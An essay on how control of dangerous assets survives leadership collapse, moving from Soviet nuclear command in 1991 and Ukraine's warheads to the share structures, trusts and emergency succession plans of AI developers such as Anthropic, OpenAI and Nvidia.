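The Soviet Union's nuclear command nearly failed four months before the state collapsed. On August 18, 1991, a group of senior officials cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea and placed him under house arrest. The next morning they announced that he was too ill to govern. The constitution gave his powers to the vice president in that case, and Vice President Gennady Yanayev, one of the coup plotters, claimed them. The succession rule was clear about who came next, but it provided no trustworthy way to establish whether the president was really ill.

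The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase, known as a Cheget, that connected them to the nuclear forces. It let its holder receive warning of an attack and send the General Staff permission to launch, but it could not launch weapons itself. The General Staff held the codes and would pass launch orders to the missile crews, submarines and bombers. The exact procedure was secret, and accounts differ on whether a launch needed the president's consent if he could not be reached.

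When the plotters cut the lines, the officers in charge of Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase lost contact with Moscow and soon took it back there. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and a leader of the coup, had the second briefcase. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third and cooperated with Yazov. For about three days, the people who had removed Gorbachev had all three briefcases, and he, the lawful commander, had no part in controlling some 30,000 nuclear weapons.

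The plotters launched no nuclear weapons, partly because they did not want a nuclear war. But a launch would also have needed many other people. According to later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to ignore any nuclear orders from the coup's leaders. If that is correct, the last safeguard was an informal understanding among three officers who had no legal right to overrule their minister. The coup collapsed on August 21. Gorbachev returned to Moscow, and the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, replaced Yazov, who had been arrested, as defense minister.

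### How Russia took over the launch codes

Gorbachev got his nuclear briefcase back after the coup but never recovered his power. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, had led the resistance to the coup, and on December 8 he and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The same agreement called for a single command over nuclear weapons. On December 21, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the four republics with long-range missiles on their soil, signed a separate accord on those weapons.

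Under these arrangements, only Russia's president could order a launch, and he had made a political promise to get the agreement of the other three leaders first. They could object by telephone, but they had no reliable technical means to stop him.

Gorbachev resigned on the evening of December 25 and signed a decree giving Yeltsin command of the strategic forces. The two men had planned to meet for the handover, but Yeltsin was so annoyed by the resignation speech that he refused to come. Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, took charge of the nuclear briefcase for him. The quarrel made little difference, because the same duty officers kept working on the same communications network under a different president. Shaposhnikov kept a briefcase of his own until mid-1993, when the joint command broke up and Russia's defence ministry took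 over his role.

### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine became independent with about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, several dozen heavy bombers and a few thousand shorter-range weapons on its territory. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Ukraine could not use it because the codes that unlocked the weapons and the command network that transmitted them were in Moscow. The long-range missiles had been built to hit the United States, and Russian specialists maintained the warheads.

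Ukraine had partial custody of the missiles but not operational control, in the terms used for AI models. Ukrainian troops could have surrounded the silos and stopped anyone from removing the missiles, and many of the rocket officers swore allegiance to the new state. Some analysts believed that Ukrainian engineers, who had designed and built many Soviet missiles, could have bypassed the locks in a year or two. Such locks give time to negotiate, and a developer could hope to gain the same time by encrypting its weights and dividing the key among several people.

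The short-range weapons, which were the easiest to steal, left first. The Soviet army had already begun to move them out of the restless Baltic and Caucasian republics before the Union broke up. Trains took the ones in Ukraine to Russia by May 1992, although Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the shipments in March because he wanted proof that Russia was destroying the weapons.

Removing the strategic warheads took four more years. Ukraine promised in May 1992 to give them up, but its parliament held out for compensation and protection against Russia. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would take the warheads apart and send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in them. An American programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar helped pay for safer rail transport and destroying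 the silos. The last warhead left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

Ukraine received protection in the form of the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and existing borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

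Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons, or deterred Russia with them, is still disputed. But the bargain was unequal, because Ukraine gave up the warheads irreversibly in return for a promise that Russia had to keep every year. A group that gives up its copy of an AI model in return for assurances about how the new leaders will use the model would be in much the same position as Ukraine.

### What differed between the two collapses

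The Soviet nuclear forces kept their middle ranks. Pay was often late and morale poor, but the code clerks, warhead guards and train crews kept working while politicians argued over who employed them. In Iraq, the Americans first let the middle ranks drift away, then barred many of them from returning. A company could easily adopt RAND's suggestion of inactive status with continued pay. New leaders who distrust the old chief executive's engineers could suspend their access but keep paying them, so the company could still draw on their knowledge.

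But keeping people in post is not enough. Bremer retained the Iraqi police, and they became a serious source of insecurity for several years because they were brutal and badly trained and the Authority was slow to reform them. The Soviet warhead guards, by contrast, were a specialised force with a narrow task that hardly changed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Which materials were being guarded mattered at least as much. The Soviet army lost plenty of ordinary weapons in the collapse. When Russian forces left Chechnya in 1992, they abandoned most of their arms there, and separatists used them against the Russian army two years later. Yet the same state, with the same unpaid soldiers, protected its warheads. It had organised that protection decades earlier, whereas American commanders in Iraq were deciding what to guard while they were fighting.

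Foreign governments also recognised one heir to the Soviet arsenal. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations within days and without a vote, and Washington strongly preferred to deal with a single nuclear successor. Ukraine disputed who owned the warheads, but it did not claim a right to launch them alone. Iraq had no single recognised successor. The Americans first suggested a quick handover, then planned a long occupation, and in November 2003 changed course again. Members of the Governing Council could not agree on a chairman, so the post rotated every month.

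Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. A foreign army had destroyed the Iraqi state, while the leaders of the Soviet republics dissolved the Soviet Union by agreement. Soviet planners had also built their nuclear command to survive the sudden death of the leadership in a war, and no one had done the same for Iraq's ministries. Chance played a part too, since the August coup might have gone differently if its leaders had been more reckless. The statistics on monarchies and dictatorships cover far more cases but include almost nothing about who held the weapons, so these two histories are most useful on that question.

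### From states to companies

A company that loses its leaders still operates within a working state. If two boards claim to run an AI developer, a court can decide between them, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a fast procedure for such disputes. A long power vacuum is therefore much less likely in a company than it was in Iraq in 2003, where there was no court that all sides would obey. But a court needs days or weeks to rule, which is too slow to help on the first evening of a dispute.

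Company disputes also rarely turn violent, but a company is more fragile because its staff are free to leave. Unlike a Soviet missile officer, who could not easily resign and join a rival arsenal, an AI researcher can move to a competitor, so a developer could lose its middle ranks without dismissing anyone.

The greatest difference between these cases and the collapse of an AI developer is that model weights can be copied. A warhead is heavy and has a serial number, and if someone takes one, the store has one fewer. When the last train carrying warheads left Ukraine in 1996, everyone could be confident that the country had none. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and although a known copy is easy to delete, nobody can prove that it was the only one.

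Bulk nuclear material is a closer parallel than warheads, and the Soviet record on it is worse. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a research plant in Podolsk near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in small portions over several months. The plant's accounts allowed for a little waste in production, so each theft passed as an expected loss. The police caught him by chance. In 1994 the United States flew nearly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent, before anyone else could take it.

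Nothing goes missing when someone copies model weights, so a developer has to detect the copying from access records and network traffic while it is happening. The people who watch those records would need to stay at work through the first hours of a collapse. The Americans in Iraq recovered some of the missing munitions by searching for years afterwards, but a developer cannot expect to find every copy of a stolen file.

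## Finding out who holds legal authority at each developer

A judge settling a dispute over who runs a developer would rely mainly on the company's documents. Anyone planning for a collapse can read many of these documents in advance and work out what would happen to the controlling votes if their holders died.

### From shareholders to staff

In an American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive and other officers give orders to the staff. Shareholders rarely give orders themselves, so an investor with 60% of the votes who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade the directors or replace them. New directors would then have to instruct the chief executive or appoint another.

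How long it takes to replace a developer's directors depends on the company's rules. In Delaware, shareholders with enough votes can often do it in a day by signing a written consent, unless the charter requires a meeting. If some directors die, the others can usually fill the empty seats, even if only one is left. If none is left, an officer or a shareholder can call an election or ask a court to order one.

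A planner needs five kinds of document:

- The certificate of incorporation, or charter, creates the classes of shares and defines what each can vote on. It overrides the bylaws.
- The bylaws cover how the board meets, how many directors must attend, who fills vacancies and what the officers may do.
- The prospectus, which a company publishes when it first sells shares to the public, summarises the charter and lists the largest holders. Annual reports and proxy statements update it.
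- Trust agreements, voting agreements and founders' agreements bind particular shareholders. Companies often keep them private.
- Board resolutions give particular officers the right to sign contracts, move money or shut down systems. They are almost always private, though an engineer who receives a disputed order needs them most.

The date of each document matters too, because even a two-month-old copy of a charter can be wrong about who elects the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October 2026 preferred shareholders, meaning investors from before the public offering, still elected one of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic went public in November under a new charter, and the founders' votes now decide that seat.

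### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of October 26, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
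| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 2% (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

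According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the two powers should not be added together, because they apply to different votes.

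If all seven founders wanted to dismiss a chief executive, they could replace three directors, but those three would still need a fourth vote from a director chosen by the trust. The trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive even if every founder objected, as long as all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed.

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October. That left six directors, who could split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, according to loops. If the chief executive had died while the seat was empty, the board would have had no tie-breaker when it had to choose his successor.

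Titles can also mislead. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company often calls him a co-founder, including in an October 14 announcement. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote in the prospectus excludes him from the group that controls the Class F share. The seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In a crisis, staff might reasonably look to Mann for leadership, but he would have no say in how the group voted the Class F share.

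### Removing the founders one at a time

The seven founders own the Class F share through Founder LLC, and a majority of its members decides how the share votes. Any four of the seven therefore control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

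The table applies these rules as the founders leave, assuming that nobody replaces them and that all the remaining members vote.

| Members left | Votes needed | Can a yes-or-no vote tie? | Does the share survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes, 1–1 | For 90 days |
| 1 | 1 | No | For 90 days |

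Losing one founder makes a deadlock more likely than losing two, because the remaining six could split evenly and five could not. Each loss also gives those who remain more power. With three left, two people would control a majority of the company's general vote.

In a deadlock, the Class A shareholders decide. If 70% of their votes back a board candidate, the founders' share casts 70% of its own votes for that candidate, who gets 70% of the total. The founders would still have some influence, because each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven hold about a seventh of all Class A votes, by a rough calculation from the holdings that Lichtenberg and Zinner report. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

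If an accident left two members on March 1, the share would lapse on May 30. Class A shareholders would then have the whole general vote and could elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The trust would still elect the majority of directors because its share has no expiry date.

Founder LLC can remove members who have quit, died, sold too many shares or given "cause", Reuters reported in September from a draft of the filing. The limit on selling is loose enough, Lichtenberg writes, that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say in the group. This matters because all seven founders have pledged to give away 80%.

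Removal for cause is the most likely of these to start a fight. The founders might disagree about whether one of them had committed serious misconduct, whereas a death certificate settles whether somebody has died. If the members decide, a group of six split three to three could fight over expelling one member, because that would give one side a three-to-two majority. A planner should therefore check how the founders' agreement defines cause and who rules on it.

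Reuters' list does not include incapacity. A founder in a coma who remained a member would count towards the total but could not vote, so in a group of six, four of the other five would have to agree. An agreement can prevent this by treating a member as absent once two doctors certify that he cannot make decisions. The Soviet constitution did not require such certification at the time of the 1991 coup.

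Dina reports that the founders can also name successors, confidentially and in ranked order. Ranking them is sensible, since a plane crash might kill both a founder and his first choice. In the draft that Reuters saw, successors counted towards the minimum of three, so they could keep the share, and the control it gives, in force long after all seven founders were gone.

Keeping the names secret avoids the crown-prince problem, and nobody can resent being passed over. But the staff and the other shareholders cannot prepare to accept a successor they cannot identify, and a rival might dispute the list when it comes out. The founders could reduce the risk of a dispute by leaving signed copies with an outside law firm. Secrecy is less dangerous here than it would be for a chief executive's successor, because shareholder votes can usually wait a few weeks, while a chief executive may have to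 make a decision about a dangerous model sooner.

If Dario Amodei died, Founder LLC would either have six members or admit his successor, the board would lose a director, and the company would need a new chief executive. Someone else would also have to vote his shares and those of the two charities. His current authority could be split among four people.

### The trust and how others can overrule it

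Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw few laws restraining the companies building it. They wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The four trustees in office are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before choosing a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei,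 according to KSL.

If one trustee died, the others could choose a replacement. If all four died together, no trustee would be left to choose new ones, but the directors they had already elected would stay in office. The company could therefore keep operating while a court or a fallback clause in the trust agreement supplied new trustees. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which may limit whom the trustees can appoint, was public.

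The trustees choose directors at Anthropic, but the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management, as Popular AI notes. A trustee would have no legal right to order an engineer to switch off a model. Under the charter in force before the offering, however, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could not veto the transfer, but the notice gave them time to ask their directors to block it.

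Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but that neither group can do so alone. This appears to be new, because loops found nothing in the earlier charter that let other shareholders override the trust. They needed the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock.

Employees have a say through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. A planner should find out what majority these votes require and what happens to the shares when an employee leaves. If several hundred employees resigned in protest at a plan by the founders, they would presumably lose the votes they could have used to block it. A mass departure could therefore weaken the trust as well as the engineering teams.

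Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they keep their share, and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone. He sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety, and the trustees' careers fit that view. They seem well qualified to choose a competent chief executive, but would probably need outside advice to judge whether a particular model was safe.

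### OpenAI's foundation

Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. Nobody at OpenAI has a controlling share to leave to an heir. The foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group after the reorganisation, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

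OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but abandoned that plan in May 2025 under public pressure, according to news reports collected by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, then negotiated conditions for the reorganisation. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation kept the safety committee that can halt a release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board only as an observer. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

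Under these conditions, two state officials could object if new leadership tried to rewrite the rules after a collapse. They would be slower to act than a majority shareholder, but they have no money at stake, and a breakaway group could not buy them out.

If Sam Altman died, the foundation would keep its votes. OpenAI would lose its chief executive and a member of both boards, and the remaining directors could replace him. The overlap between the two boards is a greater danger. They shared nearly all their members when the new structure began, so an accident at a joint meeting could remove most of the people who run the company and most of those entitled to replace them. A foundation has no shareholders who could elect a new board, so if no director survived, its officers would probably have to ask a court for help. Appointing more directors who serve only on the foundation's board would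 be an easy way to reduce this risk.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

At the other three large American developers, control depends on one or two people who hold a great many votes. Companies often give founders extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

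Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes at Alphabet, its parent company. Most of their power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. When a holder dies, these shares normally convert to shares with one vote each. Suppose each founder has 26% of the votes, all from Class B shares. If one died and his shares converted, they would lose nine-tenths of their votes, and the other founder would have about 34% of the new total. He would still be the most powerful shareholder but would no longer be part of a majority.

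Under Alphabet's charter, a founder's shares keep their extra votes for up to nine months after his death if he has arranged for the other founder to vote them. If both founders die at once, a trustee they have designated and the board has approved can vote the shares for the same period. This gives the directors time to prepare for a company without a controlling shareholder, and anyone can read the rule in advance.

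Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta but a much smaller proportion of its shares. According to the company's annual reports, his shares will go to people or organisations he has designated if he dies. The reports do not name them, so other shareholders do not know who may inherit his great influence over the company. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg has no partners who would keep their voting power while his heir settled in.

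Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026. In a comparison with Anthropic's public offering, Reuters noted that SpaceX's concentrated power with Musk. xAI had earlier given up its status as a public benefit corporation, according to a CNBC report listed by the Future of Life Institute. If Musk died, his private estate papers would determine who received his shares, and SpaceX's charter would determine whether the shares kept any extra votes after the transfer.

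Incapacity is harder to plan for than death at all these companies. If a founder owns shares in his own name, somebody with a valid power of attorney may be able to vote them. Otherwise a court has to appoint a guardian, which can take weeks, and relatives may disagree about who it should be. Many wealthy people avoid this by putting their shares in a trust that they manage until doctors certify that they no longer can, when a successor trustee takes over. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a founder has done this, but a board can ask for confirmation that a successor trustee exists without demanding the name.

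A controlling shareholder's absence need not stop the company, because the directors remain in office and can still appoint a chief executive. The danger is that weeks or months later, an heir who knows little about AI may get enough votes to replace the directors.

### Whether a mission guardian can keep its power

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are mission guardians, bodies meant to protect a company's purpose from its owners. In 2026, the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author, Reiter, argued that such guardians can fail and that others can override them.

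Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement left Ben & Jerry's social mission to an independent board, which largely chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that several US states responded by withdrawing nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

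Yet Unilever eventually prevailed. In 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream. The independent board sued but failed to stop the sale. In late 2025 the brand's next owner introduced term limits that forced out the board's long-serving chair. The guardian board had seriously harmed its parent company and still lost the dispute. Fried sees the same design in OpenAI before 2025, where a staff revolt forced the nonprofit's directors to reinstate Sam Altman.

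In both cases, the guardian had a legal right but depended on people who disagreed with it. Anthropic's rules partly provide for this by giving founders and employees a lawful way to defeat the trust together. Much the same coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. A formal vote would be more orderly than a threat to resign, but even if the trust was right, it could still lose when nearly everyone else at the company disagreed.

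Guardians differ in what they control. The board of Ben & Jerry's could not choose Unilever's directors, but a guardian that elects most of a company's board can replace the people who disagree with it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three quarters of the votes at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, used that power in October 2025. After a dispute over how quickly to renew the board, the chairman and six other directors agreed to step down, and the foundation's chairman took over. The staff did not revolt, but this was a commercial dispute, and few of the employees had rival employers competing for them as AI researchers do.

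Fried and Reiter's examples also concern guardians in conflict with owners or managers who were alive, organised and determined to win. After a sudden death, a guardian may face no such opponent. A trust or foundation that can lawfully fill the board immediately gives the staff an obvious authority to follow. At Meta or SpaceX, that role could fall to an heir whom most of the staff have never met. A guardian is therefore likely to be more useful after a leader dies than when it has to remove one whom the staff support.

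## Deciding who acts when a chief executive dies, resigns or is removed

A trust or foundation can fill empty board seats, but engineers take their orders from officers, so a company also needs a working chief executive the same day. McDonald's did this twice in 2004. Its chief executive, James Cantalupo, died suddenly in April during a company convention, and within hours the directors promoted Charlie Bell, the chief operating officer. Bell learned a few weeks later that he had cancer and stepped down in November. Jim Skinner, another executive, took over at once.

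An emergency succession plan is a short document that lets directors act quickly. It names an interim leader and several deputies, explains how to determine whether the chief executive is unable to work, limits what the interim leader may do, and sets a date for choosing a permanent successor. The board should approve the plan in advance, and review it at least once a year because the people named in it may change jobs.

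### Naming the deputies

The number of deputies the list needs depends on whether one event could remove several of them. Suppose each of three deputies has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night. If these chances are independent, all three will be unreachable 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 3% chance that the crisis removes all three at once, because they were on the same plane or resigned in support of the same boss, the list fails about 3.1% of the time.

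A fourth deputy from the same circle would barely change that figure. A deputy from outside it, such as an independent director who understands the technology, would cut it to about 0.3%, assuming this person can also be reached nine times out of ten. Everyone on the list should also agree in advance to serve. A deputy who first hears of the job during a crisis may refuse it, or accept and then side with the person who has just left.

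Delaware law also lets a company prepare for the loss of its board. Under emergency bylaws, people on a list the directors approved beforehand can count as directors when too few actual directors can attend a meeting. The statute covers attacks, epidemics and other catastrophes. It is less clear whether it covers a plane crash that kills most of one company's directors, so a company would need legal advice before relying on the bylaws in that case.

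### Establishing incapacity

The Soviet plotters of 1991 could claim that Gorbachev was ill because nobody independent had to confirm it. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution shows how to require such confirmation. The vice president can take over from a president who is unable to serve only if a majority of the cabinet agrees. The president can then declare himself fit. If the vice president and cabinet dispute this within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two thirds of both houses vote against him.

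A company could copy most of this. Two doctors would certify that the chief executive cannot make decisions, and a majority of the independent directors would confirm it. Anyone in line to take over would be excluded from the vote. The chief executive would have to sign a medical release in advance, since doctors cannot otherwise discuss a patient with the board. If he later said he had recovered, the same directors would decide by a fixed date whether he had.

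A board can take days to name an acting chief executive. Oscar Munoz, the chief executive of United Airlines, had a heart attack on October 15, 2015, and the board named the general counsel, Brett Hart, as acting chief executive four days later. An airline can wait that long because its operations managers know how to keep the planes flying. An AI developer might need a decision sooner, for example if it discovered on the first night that criminals were using its model to attack hospitals.

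The plan therefore needs a second, faster trigger. For example, if the chief executive has not answered on two agreed channels within an hour, the next person on the list could decide urgent questions until the chief executive responds. Someone could abuse this trigger by cutting the telephone lines, as the Soviet plotters did, or by imitating a deputy with a cloned voice. Staff should call back on a known number before they act, and the stand-in's powers should be narrow.

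### Limiting the interim leader

An interim chief executive who hopes to keep the job has a reason to impress the board quickly. Chen, Luo and colleagues found in a 2015 study of American companies that interim chief executives tended to inflate reported earnings, and that those who did so were more likely to win the permanent post. At an AI developer, an interim chief executive with the same ambition could rush the release of a new model.

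The remedy is to make stopping easier than starting. One possible division of powers is the following.

| Decision during the interim period | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Delay a release or restrict a deployed model | The interim leader alone |
| Restore a model after a safety halt | The interim leader and the head of safety together |
| Release a more capable model | The same two people, with the board's approval |
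| Change the safety policy or dismiss the head of safety | The full board only |
| Sell the company or transfer the weights | Nobody, except to keep the company solvent or obey the law |

These limits work only if staff know them, because an engineer who has never seen the table cannot tell that an order to release a model exceeds the interim leader's powers. Halting a model can also harm people who depend on it, so the plan might require a second officer to confirm any halt within three days.

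An interim chief executive's narrow powers become a problem if they last too long, because competitors keep releasing models while the company waits. Ballinger and Marcel (2010) found that companies that used an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail later, especially when the interim leader was not the board chair. Selection probably explains some of this, since a company in trouble is more likely to lose its leader without a successor ready. The finding is still a good reason to set a deadline. The interim leader's authority could expire after 90 days unless the directors vote to renew it, which would force them to choose a permanent successor or explain why they have not.

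### Studies of sudden deaths and illnesses

Most departures are poor evidence of how much a chief executive matters, because boards tend to dismiss leaders when business is already bad. Deaths and illnesses are better evidence, as they were for monarchs, because their timing has little to do with the company's performance.

Young companies seem to depend heavily on their founders. Becker and Hvide studied more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died while running firms they had founded. Sales fell by about 60% on average, and employment by about 17%, compared with similar firms whose founders lived. In large companies, the effect can be positive or negative. In 1985, Johnson, Magee and colleagues examined 53 sudden deaths of senior American executives and found that share prices tended to rise when a founder died. Investors may have thought that some founders had stayed too long, or that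 a takeover had become possible.

Investors have come to care more about who is in charge. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) studied share prices after 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2009, and found that the price movements, up or down, grew markedly over the period. This could mean that leaders have become more important or only that shareholders believe they have.

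Shorter absences also do damage. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records and found that companies' profitability and investment fell when their chief executives were in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and an AI developer fits both descriptions. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital. The results suggest that deputies could not fully replace the chief executive even for a few weeks, although most of the companies were small and had few managers to spare.

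A developer also depends on its leading scientists. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. An emergency plan should therefore cover the chief scientist, whose loss will probably reduce colleagues' output for longer than it takes to find a replacement.

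None of these studies measured the quality of safety decisions. A share price may rise because a new leader is willing to take risks that the old one refused, so a change that benefits shareholders could still harm everybody else.

### Nvidia's 11 days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia supplies the frontier developers and designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. It recently lost its famous co-founder, Jensen Huang, with almost no warning. He had led the company since its founding in 1993.

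On November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board announced an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. The directors still supported him then, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). Three days later, *The New York Times* reported that he had also had a relationship with an executive who reported directly to him. On November 12, he resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately.

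In the same announcement, NVIDIA named Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive. She kept her old job. The board also appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair. Jones had been a director since 1993 and knew the business well, but Forlini (2026), in *Nvidia’s new chairman Harvey Jones is a ‘charming elder statesman’*, asked whether he bore some responsibility for the crisis he now had to manage.

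The company thus had no gap in formal authority, but it seems to have had little else ready. Earlier that day, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Working With Outside Firm to Identify CEO Candidates* (2026) reported that directors were still considering whether to appoint a temporary chief. AFP's *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026) noted that there was no known succession plan. In Cameron's *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026), John Coffee, a corporate governance expert at Columbia Law School, said that Huang seemed to have deliberately avoided creating a number two.

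This is the crown-prince problem again. A leader with no deputy has no internal rival, but the board then has nobody to promote. Bloomberg reported that an outside firm was already helping with the search, but two days later EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026) reported that the directors were still choosing one.

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% at one point on the day Jensen Huang resigned but closed only 4.34% lower, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the loss since the start of that week at about $800 billion. Much of the fall came before Huang resigned, so it also reflects fear of what the investigations might find. An Nvidia reseller told Martin's publication that at least one customer had already paused a purchase for that reason.

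Kress did well in her first public test. On November 17 she reported quarterly revenue of $115.84 billion and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts expected, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The shares rose about 4% that evening. Huang had said the same day that he would be honoured to return. Jones replied that the board had unanimously accepted his resignation and didn't intend to reinstate him, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026).

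Six days later, on November 23, the board unanimously reinstated him after pressure from inside and outside the company. An internal post urging his return had drawn over 1,600 comments from employees by November 13, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (2026). An open letter gathered more than 150,000 names, including Elon Musk's. Its organisers counted over 7,500 current employees among them, but nobody could verify the signatures, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026).

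President Trump also wanted Huang back, and he took credit for the result. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). NVIDIA said that its directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour, and that information from senior US officials had made them confident his return posed no security risk. In both accounts, the government played a large part in the decision. A governance expert told CBS News that the directors had shown a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*).

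*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Varghese) reports that the company's shares then jumped by more than 30%. Even a competent interim leader and excellent results had not convinced shareholders that the company could do as well without its founder.

In early December 2026, Huang is again president, chief executive and a director. Jones remains chair, and Kress is again only chief financial officer. The board's investigation of the foreign intelligence effort that reportedly targeted Huang continues, as do several in Congress. Nvidia has set up a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

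The board quickly decided who should act as chief executive, but it was much less prepared for a former leader who wanted his job back. A succession plan can require the board to treat him like any other candidate and to finish its investigation first. Directors could still waive this rule under pressure, but they would have to do so openly.

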